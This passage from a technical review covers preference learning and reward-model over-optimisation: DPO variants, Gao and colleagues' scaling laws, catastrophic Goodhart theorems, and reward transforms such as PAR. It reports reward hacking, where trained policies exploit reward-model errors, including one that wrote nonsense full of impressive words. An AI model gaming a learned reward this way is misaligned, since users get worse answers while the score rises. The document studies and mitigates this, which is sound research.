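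Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found a related gap between ratios and probabilities. They tested four chat models, trained with DPO or RLHF, on a set of human comparisons. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. Without this adjustment, perfect training would have achieved a median of 93% to 99%, depending on the model.

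This is partly because a strong bias in the reference policy can remain after training. In the earlier example, where the reference favours the rejected answer by 1,000 to 1, the logistic loss at β = 0.1 must fall from 0.69 to 0.41 before the model favours the preferred answer. This doesn't show that preferred answers became less likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

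*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO at β = 0.05, on preferences chosen to favour self-expression values. The model began to end its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the researchers raised β to 0.2 to avoid this. The behaviour looks like the result of probability moving to answers outside the data. However, the paper doesn't report the probabilities of the training answers, so the cause could also have been a learning rate too high for that β.

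Several remedies constrain each answer separately. Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to the loss. One pulls the log of the ratio between the preferred answer's probabilities under the trained and reference policies towards 1/(2β), and the other pulls the same quantity for the rejected answer towards −1/(2β). DPOP adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference policy.

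Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead separate the preference loss from the reference policy. Their method, TYPO, minimises

ln(1 + π(rejected)/π(preferred)) + λ × KL(reference policy, policy)

where π is the policy's probability for an answer. Training estimates the KL term from answers sampled from the reference policy, so it also protects answers that appear in no comparison. With two answers, an evenly split reference and unanimous votes, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 95% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 75% at λ = 1. DPO's optimum, by contrast, gives it every time.

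The evidence on these remedies is mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested Cal-DPO and three other losses that score each answer separately, along with four that compare the answers. On the summaries, Cal-DPO did as well as DPO and IPO, with a win rate of 91.4%. On the chat benchmark with the 8-billion-parameter model, the four separate losses scored between 13.5% and 17.3%, below all four comparative ones. The same split appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They suggest that separate losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower the scores of all answers to a prompt, which doesn't help to rank them. In Li's maths experiment, by contrast, DPOP solved 53.6% of the problems and Cal-DPO 52.2%, against 49.8% for DPO, although neither difference was significant after correction.

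## Extreme rewards under policy optimisation

In the optimal KL-penalised policy, every reward appears divided by β. Doubling all the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving β, and either change concentrates the policy on its highest-scoring answers. Calandriello and colleagues call the strength of the penalty a temperature for this reason. With a logistic link, the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, so training multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by

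exp(d/β) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. If the rewards are the logarithms of these shares and the reference policy gives each option equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 outputs the first option 99.996% of the time.

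### What changing β can undo

Changing β fully compensates for noisier judgements if the noise grows by the same factor on every pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a labeller whose noise doubles, so that a pair once labelled correctly 90% of the time is now labelled correctly only 75% of the time. The fitted logistic reward gap halves, from 2.20 to 1.10, and halving β as well restores the original policy.

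It can't compensate for a differently shaped link. In this table, the first two columns of factors use β = 0.5, and the last uses the β at which the normal link matches the logistic one for a 99.9% preference:

| Share preferring A | Logistic, β = 0.5 | Normal, β = 0.5 | Normal, β = 0.357 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 81 | 60 | 308 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 1,700 | 33,000 |
| 99.9% | 998,001 | 19,000 | 998,000 |
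| 99.99% | 100 million | 140,000 | 17 million |

After the adjustment, the policy under the normal link reacts more strongly than the policy under the logistic link to all preferences weaker than 99.9%, and less strongly to all stronger ones.

β does not remove the reference policy's bias either. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the vote shares if the reference gives both answers equal probability, but *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) found that real references are rarely close to even. When the researchers sampled two answers to a prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because longer answers are less probable. Slocum and colleagues propose separate settings for how sharply the policy responds to rewards and how much weight the reference gets. They found that quality fell when they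 reduced the sharpness too far. One possible reason is that a sharp policy filters out random disagreement among raters, much as a majority vote does. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the training data, and much of that disagreement is probably random.

### Why the highest rewards have the least support

A reward model learns only from differences in reward between the answers in its training pairs. Those answers usually come from the reference policy or a similar model, so the data contain little information about answers that such models rarely give. Optimisation then raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers, including these rare ones.

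Suppose that all answers to a prompt are equally good, and that one in a million has some odd feature. A dataset with 100,000 comparisons for this prompt has an 82% chance of containing none of these answers, so the feature's effect on the learned reward depends on how the network generalises. If the network scores these answers 1.38 too high, which is about the gap for an 80% preference, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces one of them half the time. This raises the expected learned reward by 0.69, while the KL penalty is 0.62.

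High rewards are also suspect when the network generalises well, because picking the highest scores favours answers whose errors happen to be positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a true reward and an independent error that are both normally distributed. The real share of any gain in learned reward is then

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

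If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. This effect makes the learned reward too high, but by itself it never makes the policy worse. The policy gets worse only if something else goes wrong at high rewards. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality throughout the training data but not in answers longer than any in it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a useful reward can lead to a bad policy. The reference policy gives three answers 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score that favours the third answer enough to rank it first. If the spurious score is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, average acceptability rises from 0.74 before training to 0.82 at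 β = 0.1, but drops to 0.47 at β = 0.02, where the policy gives the third answer 86% of the time.

An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every reward is an error that changes no ranking and does no harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on selection among sampled answers, where true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which answers the errors favour.

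### How over-optimisation scales

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Since human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

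The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold reward was close to

D(a − bD) for best-of-n sampling

D(a − b ln D) for reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Taken literally, the formulas imply that best-of-n sampling loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The constant b shrank steadily as the proxies grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

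Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher gold reward than policies trained without one. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, and was less useful than its standard justification suggests. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. It applied the reinforcement-learning formula to them, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in D did about as well as the formula, so the evidence for the exact shape is weak.

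Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, used maths and multiple-choice questions with known solutions. As they increased the number of samples to 1,024, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer typically rose and then fell.

Over-optimisation also occurs with rewards that don't come from a preference link. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models on rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of criteria. In one experiment, on medical questions, the score from a separate gold evaluation peaked at 31.2% around step 240 then declined, while the training score on the same questions kept rising to 72%. In another, on science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

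Fresh feedback helps, but less each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports this for repeated rounds of retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts something similar. If training covers the same total distance D in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by bD ln k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. (The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.)

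### The value of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

This result comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. A KL budget of K limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, because high rewards are rare under a normal distribution and moving towards them uses up KL. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and the highest reward among them is limited. The budget should therefore grow with log M, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

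Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward at any N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Reweighting the samples to imitate a KL-penalised policy gave similar results.

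The experiment shows clearly that returns to data diminish fast. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. It is less clear whether the gain follows √(log M) or log M. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, although √(log M) did significantly better for the two larger ones on noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, and they used the gold scores to find the best N, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

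### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, so one might hope that it also limits the damage from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how often large errors occur. They write the learned reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed, in their definition, if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−ct) for every positive c, however small.

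Their first theorem says that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, some policies have an average learned reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of answers above it to c/t, for some constant c. These answers are worth at least t each, so they add at least c to the average reward. The KL cost is about

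(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

This table gives the result for c = 10 with two different tails:

| P(U > t) | Threshold t | Gain in average learned reward | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−t) (light) | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| exp(−t) (light) | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

When rewards have a heavy tail under the reference policy, the trained policy can get the same gain in reward from ever rarer and more extreme answers, with almost no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty never falls this way when the tail is light, because extreme answers are too improbable under the reference policy.

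A second theorem shows that, for any light-tailed quantity, the change in its average approaches zero as the policy's KL divergence approaches zero. A third extends the first result to language models, which build an answer token by token and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. If V is light-tailed but the errors make U heavy-tailed, some policies earn unlimited learned reward with negligible KL divergence, while their true value is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. None of these three theorems requires V and X to be independent.

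The fourth theorem is the optimistic one, and it does need independence. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The normal case shows why. The optimal policy raises the average of V by the variance of V divided by β, whatever the variance of the error. If errors make up 90% of the variance in rewards, only a tenth of the gain in learned reward is real, but that tenth keeps growing as the penalty weakens. (Strictly, the tails have to fall faster than any exponential. With an exponential tail, the penalised objective has no maximum once β is small enough.)

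Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, which picks at random among answers with a learned reward above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to its starting level if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are light-tailed. These results again assume independence, and a weaker assumption isn't enough. Suppose that V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for unusually good or bad answers, but for answers with V between −1 and 1 it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of V and has a light tail. Yet nearly all the very highest scores belong to answers with V just below 1, so the average true value levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but a very high score is much likelier for an answer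 near the top of that range.)

Kwa and colleagues use this kind of dependence to explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' results even though reward models generally look light-tailed. They also stress that only some high-scoring policies are catastrophic. With a fixed β, they think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve true value.

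### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant rewards looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

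Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama would almost never produce it (its log probability was about −1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead draw all its answers from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's texts.

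This is decent evidence that ordinary sampling from a chat model doesn't produce heavy-tailed rewards, but weaker evidence about what optimisation might find. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 can draw all its answers from the top 1 in 22,000, and 16,000 samples would contain fewer than one such answer on average. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light-tailed total reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

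Some of this literature uses "heavy-tailed" in another sense. Hsu and colleagues rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if many answers score close to 1. They found that the share of such answers differs greatly between prompts. By Kwa and colleagues' definition, all these distributions are light-tailed because the rewards are bounded.

### Training on rewards with artificially heavy tails

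In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To see what heavy tails would do, they took the rewards from a small proxy model, centred and rescaled them, and raised their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign. With the 8th power, a rescaled reward of 3 becomes 6,561 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.004. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed rewards with a KL penalty and scored its answers with a stronger reward model. As the policy moved away from the reference, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

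The transformation never changes which of two answers has the higher reward, so the collapse came from the spacing of the rewards, or at least from how that spacing interacted with the proxy's existing errors.

Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, prevented the collapse. For a Rényi divergence of order 2, the optimal policy weights each answer by how far its reward exceeds a threshold. An answer 10 units above the threshold gets 10 times the weight of an answer 1 unit above it, whereas a KL penalty with β = 1 gives it 8,103 times the weight. Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence. Their guarantee also requires tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive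 θ, up to scale, which excludes Cauchy tails.

### Judgement noise and reward error

Kwa and colleagues' theorems concern the error in the learned reward across answers, whereas the link describes the noise in human judgements. To measure the tail of the reward error, you would score many sampled answers with one finished reward model and record how far each reward is from the truth. For the tail of the judgement noise, you would collect many judgements of one pair of answers, record how often people pick the worse one, then repeat this for pairs with larger and larger gaps in quality.

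Judgement noise and error in the learned reward can each occur without the other. Gao and colleagues' labels had no judgement noise, because the answer with the higher gold score always won, but their policies still over-optimised. If people judged with Cauchy noise, the learned reward could still have no error, provided the developer used the Cauchy link and had unlimited comparisons of every answer. Noise matters mainly because it makes the available data less informative. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of them, the peak gold reward still grew roughly as √(log M), though the fit was looser.

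### Could a heavy-tailed link produce heavy-tailed rewards?

None of these studies trained a reward model with a heavy-tailed link. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bradley-Terry as still the typical choice for learned reward models. The following is therefore inferred from the formulas.

Suppose every answer competes against the same rival, and the developer knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to that rival. If these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rewards computed from them have the same distribution as the assumed noise. The logistic link therefore produces rewards with a light, exponential tail. The Cauchy link produces Cauchy-distributed rewards, whose tail is so heavy that they have no average. Making near-unanimous wins rarer thins the Cauchy tail, but the tail remains heavy if the chance that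 the share preferring the rival is below u falls only as some power of u.

A heavy-tailed link produces heavy-tailed learned rewards when people agree more often than the link predicts, or when the true rewards are already heavy-tailed. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed across answers and that people choose according to the logistic link. Fitting a Cauchy link instead turns a large true reward gap d into a learned gap of roughly 0.4 × exp(d). The exponential of a normal variable is lognormal, which is heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues' first theorem applies. If people actually chose with Cauchy noise, they would still disagree fairly often at large gaps, and the same fit would recover the normally distributed rewards.

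Rewards stretched in this way still rank every answer correctly, so their heavy tail isn't harmful in itself. A policy could exploit the tail by giving a superb answer once in a billion times, which would yield a huge average reward but no noticeable benefit to users. A policy could also get a high reward by giving superb answers often. The theorem doesn't determine which of these policies training would produce.

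Mistakes about near-unanimous pairs are more dangerous. Suppose a good answer wins 99% of comparisons with the rival, and the network wrongly predicts that a poor answer would win 99.99% of comparisons with the same rival. With the logistic link and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the poor answer against the good one by about 100. With the Cauchy link, the poor answer's reward is about 4,000 units higher than the good one's, so the multiplier has more than 1,700 digits.

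Several things could keep such rewards from appearing in practice. For example, a lapse rate of 1% would limit the true reward gaps under the Cauchy link to 81. When each pair has only one label, the network and early stopping limit the rewards instead, though perhaps less tightly under the Cauchy link, where gaps with no opposing labels grow fastest. One could test this directly by training two reward models on the same comparisons, one with each link, and comparing their highest rewards on a large set of new answers.

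## Bounding a learned reward before optimising it

A developer who worries about extreme rewards can keep the logistic fit and pass each reward through a bounded function before reinforcement learning. This takes a few lines of code and no new preference data. The bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, whatever errors it contains.

The commonly used functions flatten in different places. In the table, r is the learned reward, d is the answer's reward minus the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, and F is the logistic function. Low, middle and high mean d values of −5, 0 and 5, except for clipping, where they mean rewards below, between and above the limits.

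| Transform | New reward | Slope, low | Slope, middle | Slope, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping | r, held between two limits | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-max | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 1/(r_max − r_min) | The same | The same |
| Log-sigmoid | ln F(d) | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | F(d) | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the log-sigmoid transform. It has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit, so improving a very bad answer still raises the transformed reward substantially. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed PAR, which flattens at both ends and is steepest where the answer is about as good as the reference answer.

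Both transforms need the reference answer because comparisons don't determine the overall level of rewards for each prompt. If one prompt's rewards were all 5 higher than another's, applying F directly to r would give the first prompt a slope of 0.007 and the second a slope of 0.25, even though that offset is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as theory predicts. Fu and colleagues found that a sigmoid without a reference did much worse than PAR. A single reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

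### Log-sigmoid and PAR as probabilities

Wang and colleagues derive their transform from a definition. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer. By Bayes' rule, a policy that samples from the reference policy's good answers gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × P(good)

Raising P(good) to the power 1/β lets the developer control how strongly the policy favours good answers. The optimal KL-penalised policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), which equals P(good)^(1/β) if the reward is ln P(good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward is ln F(d).

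PAR uses the probability instead of its logarithm. Its reward is the average of F(d) over several answers sampled from the reference policy. This average is the fitted chance that the answer being scored beats one drawn from that policy. PAR is therefore a case of ΨPO with Ψ(p) = p, like IPO. Unlike IPO, which learns directly from votes, PAR takes its win probabilities, and any errors in them, from the reward model.

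This table shows how much each reward multiplies the odds of a better answer against a worse one when β = 1:

| Chance of beating the reference answer | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% instead of 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 60% instead of 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% instead of 99% | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Wang and colleagues use the last row to argue for their transform. If the reference answer is already good, a person would see little difference between the two answers that beat it, and a learned reward probably can't rank them reliably. But the transform also shrinks real differences at the high end. If the reference answer is mediocre, an answer that beats it 99.9% of the time may be much better than one that beats it 99% of the time.

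*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses a related reward that keeps only the ranking of answers. It replaces an answer's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. This is also a win rate, but it treats the higher-scoring answer as certain to win. Because the quantile doesn't depend on the spacing of the rewards, two reward models fitted with different links would give the same quantiles if they ranked the answers in the same order, though their PAR values would differ.

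### One epoch of training with each reward

Fu and colleagues compared the transforms by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains the policy alongside a second network, the critic, that predicts the policy's reward. Each run lasted one epoch with β = 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and graded conversations out of 10 on MT-Bench.

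| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipping around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |

(The starting model scored 4.56 on MT-Bench.)

The policy trained on the raw reward ended up writing nonsense full of impressive words. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace and defence, it began, "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

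The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% depends on when training stopped. The raw-reward policy improved before it got worse, so a developer tracking the win rate would have kept an earlier checkpoint. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. PAR mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. Its lead over min-max scaling is also small, given that each method seems to have been run only once.

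The poor result for the log-sigmoid conflicts with Wang and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with many values of β, and compared policies with equal KL divergence. The log-sigmoid did better than the raw reward at every level of divergence, both when scored by a larger reward model and when scored by a prompted PaLM 2 judge. For helpfulness, β ranged from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed reward, which is 4 to 28 times the 0.005 used in the Gemma experiment. The log-sigmoid may need a stronger penalty than 0.005. It also has no lower limit, so very bad answers can still produce large negative rewards, which make the critic's task harder.

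### Limits that move with the policy

Fu and colleagues clipped rewards to within one standard deviation of a running mean. This slows the policy's move towards extreme rewards but doesn't stop it, because the limit rises with the policy's average reward. Suppose the mean starts at 0 and the standard deviation stays at 1. At first, an answer with a reward of 5 counts for no more than an answer with a reward of 1. Once the mean reaches 4, the limit is 5, so the first answer receives its full reward and training favours it over the second.

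Fu and colleagues also tested capping rewards at constant values such as 5, and found that lower caps did more to prevent reward hacking. The raw reward is still linear below the cap, so the developer has to know roughly where it stops being reliable.

Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation scales every gap between rewards by the same factor, so at any moment the optimal policy is the same as for the raw reward with β multiplied by the standard deviation. If the policy's answers become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks, and the effective KL penalty weakens just when the policy is collapsing onto a few answers.

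Min-max scaling also uses running values, so its success needs another explanation. It divides by the whole range of rewards seen so far. If that range is 20, β = 0.005 has the same effect as β = 0.1 with the raw reward. Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the raw reward's win rate, so min-max scaling may have helped mostly by strengthening the KL penalty relative to the reward. A new extreme reward widens the range and strengthens the penalty further, but this rescaling doesn't make high rewards less attractive relative to moderate ones. In a second epoch of training, the win rate fell under min-max scaling but stayed high under PAR.

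### Results by model and algorithm

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the raw reward on four models and three reinforcement-learning algorithms, using Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a critic, as PPO does, but lacks PPO's limits on the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead samples several answers to each prompt and compares each with the group's average. The percentages below are approximate win rates against the starting model.

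| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declined late; PAR kept improving | Raw fell to 40%; PAR reached 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to 0%; PAR stable | Raw fell to 0%; PAR improved modestly | Both declined slightly |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapsed; PAR stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw fell from 68% to 52%; PAR ended at 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Little difference | Both stable, with little gain | Raw reached 84%; PAR reached 81% |

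PAR helped most where the raw reward made training with a critic collapse, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from stabilising training. The critic learns by squared error, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training, and a bad critic then misdirects the policy. Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem that limits the variance of the critic's target to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. At their γ of 0.999 the limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. More directly, PAR gives each answer a single reward between 0 and 1, at its end, and the variance of such a reward can't exceed 1/4.

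DPO, which has no explicit reward to bound, did better than PAR in several of these settings. On Llama3.1-8B it reached about 74%, compared with 62% for PAR with GRPO.

GRPO also undoes part of the transformation. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so min-max scaling would have no effect at all on this step. PAR's flat top survives only partly. Suppose that four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 above the reference answer. PAR squeezes them into a range of 0.006, and GRPO then stretches that range back out:

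| Gap to the reference answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's signal with the raw reward | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| GRPO's signal with PAR | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

PAR can still help when one score is far from the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A long, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8. Because the good answer scores below the group's mean of 9, GRPO discourages it (−0.15), while strongly encouraging the bad one (+1.66). If the other two answers scored 5 and 3, and the reference answer scored 5, PAR would change these signals to +0.86 for the good answer and +0.99 for the bad one. Training would then encourage both, but would still encourage the bad answer more.

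In an independent test of PAR under GRPO, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, trained two Qwen3 models on Anthropic's data. PAR raised the average score from an AI judge from 0.835 to 0.849 for the smaller model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for the larger one. The bound probably did not cause these gains. The average learned rewards were below 0.1, and the logistic curve is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so GRPO's standardising would cancel PAR almost completely unless the researchers first rescaled the rewards. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, where standardising cancels any increasing transform, PAR changed the scores by −0.5 and +0.2 points out of 100, which is probably noise.

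### The ranking stays the same

The main objection to these methods is that they can't correct a wrong ranking. If the reward model scores a bad answer above a good one to the same prompt, every increasing transform keeps it there. Best-of-n sampling would therefore return the same answer with the raw reward, the log-sigmoid or PAR. Averaging PAR over more reference answers doesn't help, because an average of increasing functions is itself increasing. (A cap can at least turn a wrong ranking into a tie.)

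Wang and colleagues improved best-of-n sampling only when they added two rewards together. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum. After applying the log-sigmoid to each reward, the balanced answer has the higher sum, because 0.90 × 0.90 is larger than 0.45 × 0.99.

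With a single reward, a transform can still change the policy through the KL penalty. Suppose that the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 89% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time and a faulty answer 1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary answer 0 and the good one 3, but gives the faulty one 8. If the ordinary answer serves as the reference answer, the optimal policies are:

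| Reward | Good / faulty, β = 1 | Good / faulty, β = 0.1 | Good / faulty, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6% / 91% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Min-max | 14% / 3% | 2% / 98% | 0% / 100% |
| Log-sigmoid | 17% / 2% | 85% / 14% | 7% / 93% |
| PAR | 15% / 2% | 80% / 13% | 8% / 92% |
| Fixed cap at 3 | 65% / 6% | 91% / 9% | 91% / 9% |

Strengthening the penalty on the raw reward could not match the improvement at β = 0.1. With the raw reward, no value of β produces the good answer more than 24% of the time, because any penalty weak enough to favour it over the ordinary answer favours the faulty answer even more. The log-sigmoid and PAR shrink the faulty answer's false advantage from 5 to about 0.05 and leave the good answer with a much larger lead over the ordinary one.

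But that advantage never reaches zero, so a small enough β makes the faulty answer likely again. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that the policy's distance from its starting point depends on the reward's bound divided by β, so a weaker penalty needs a tighter bound. With β = 0.005, as in the Gemma experiment, PAR's optimal policy in this example would give the faulty answer 99.9% of the time. The optimal policy could multiply the odds between two answers by as much as exp(200), which is no limit in practice. Much of PAR's success in that experiment must therefore come from what happened before training reached the optimum, including the stabler critic and the weak gradients at high rewards. The cap does best in this example only because it equals the good answer's reward. With a cap of 5, the optimal policy would mostly give the faulty answer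 at β = 0.1.

A transform also helps less when the misranked answers lie on the steep part of the curve. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win probability matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. PAR's slope is still 64% of its maximum at 0.8 and doesn't fall below a fifth of the maximum until about 0.95, so PAR still rewards the policy for raising its score well into the unreliable region.

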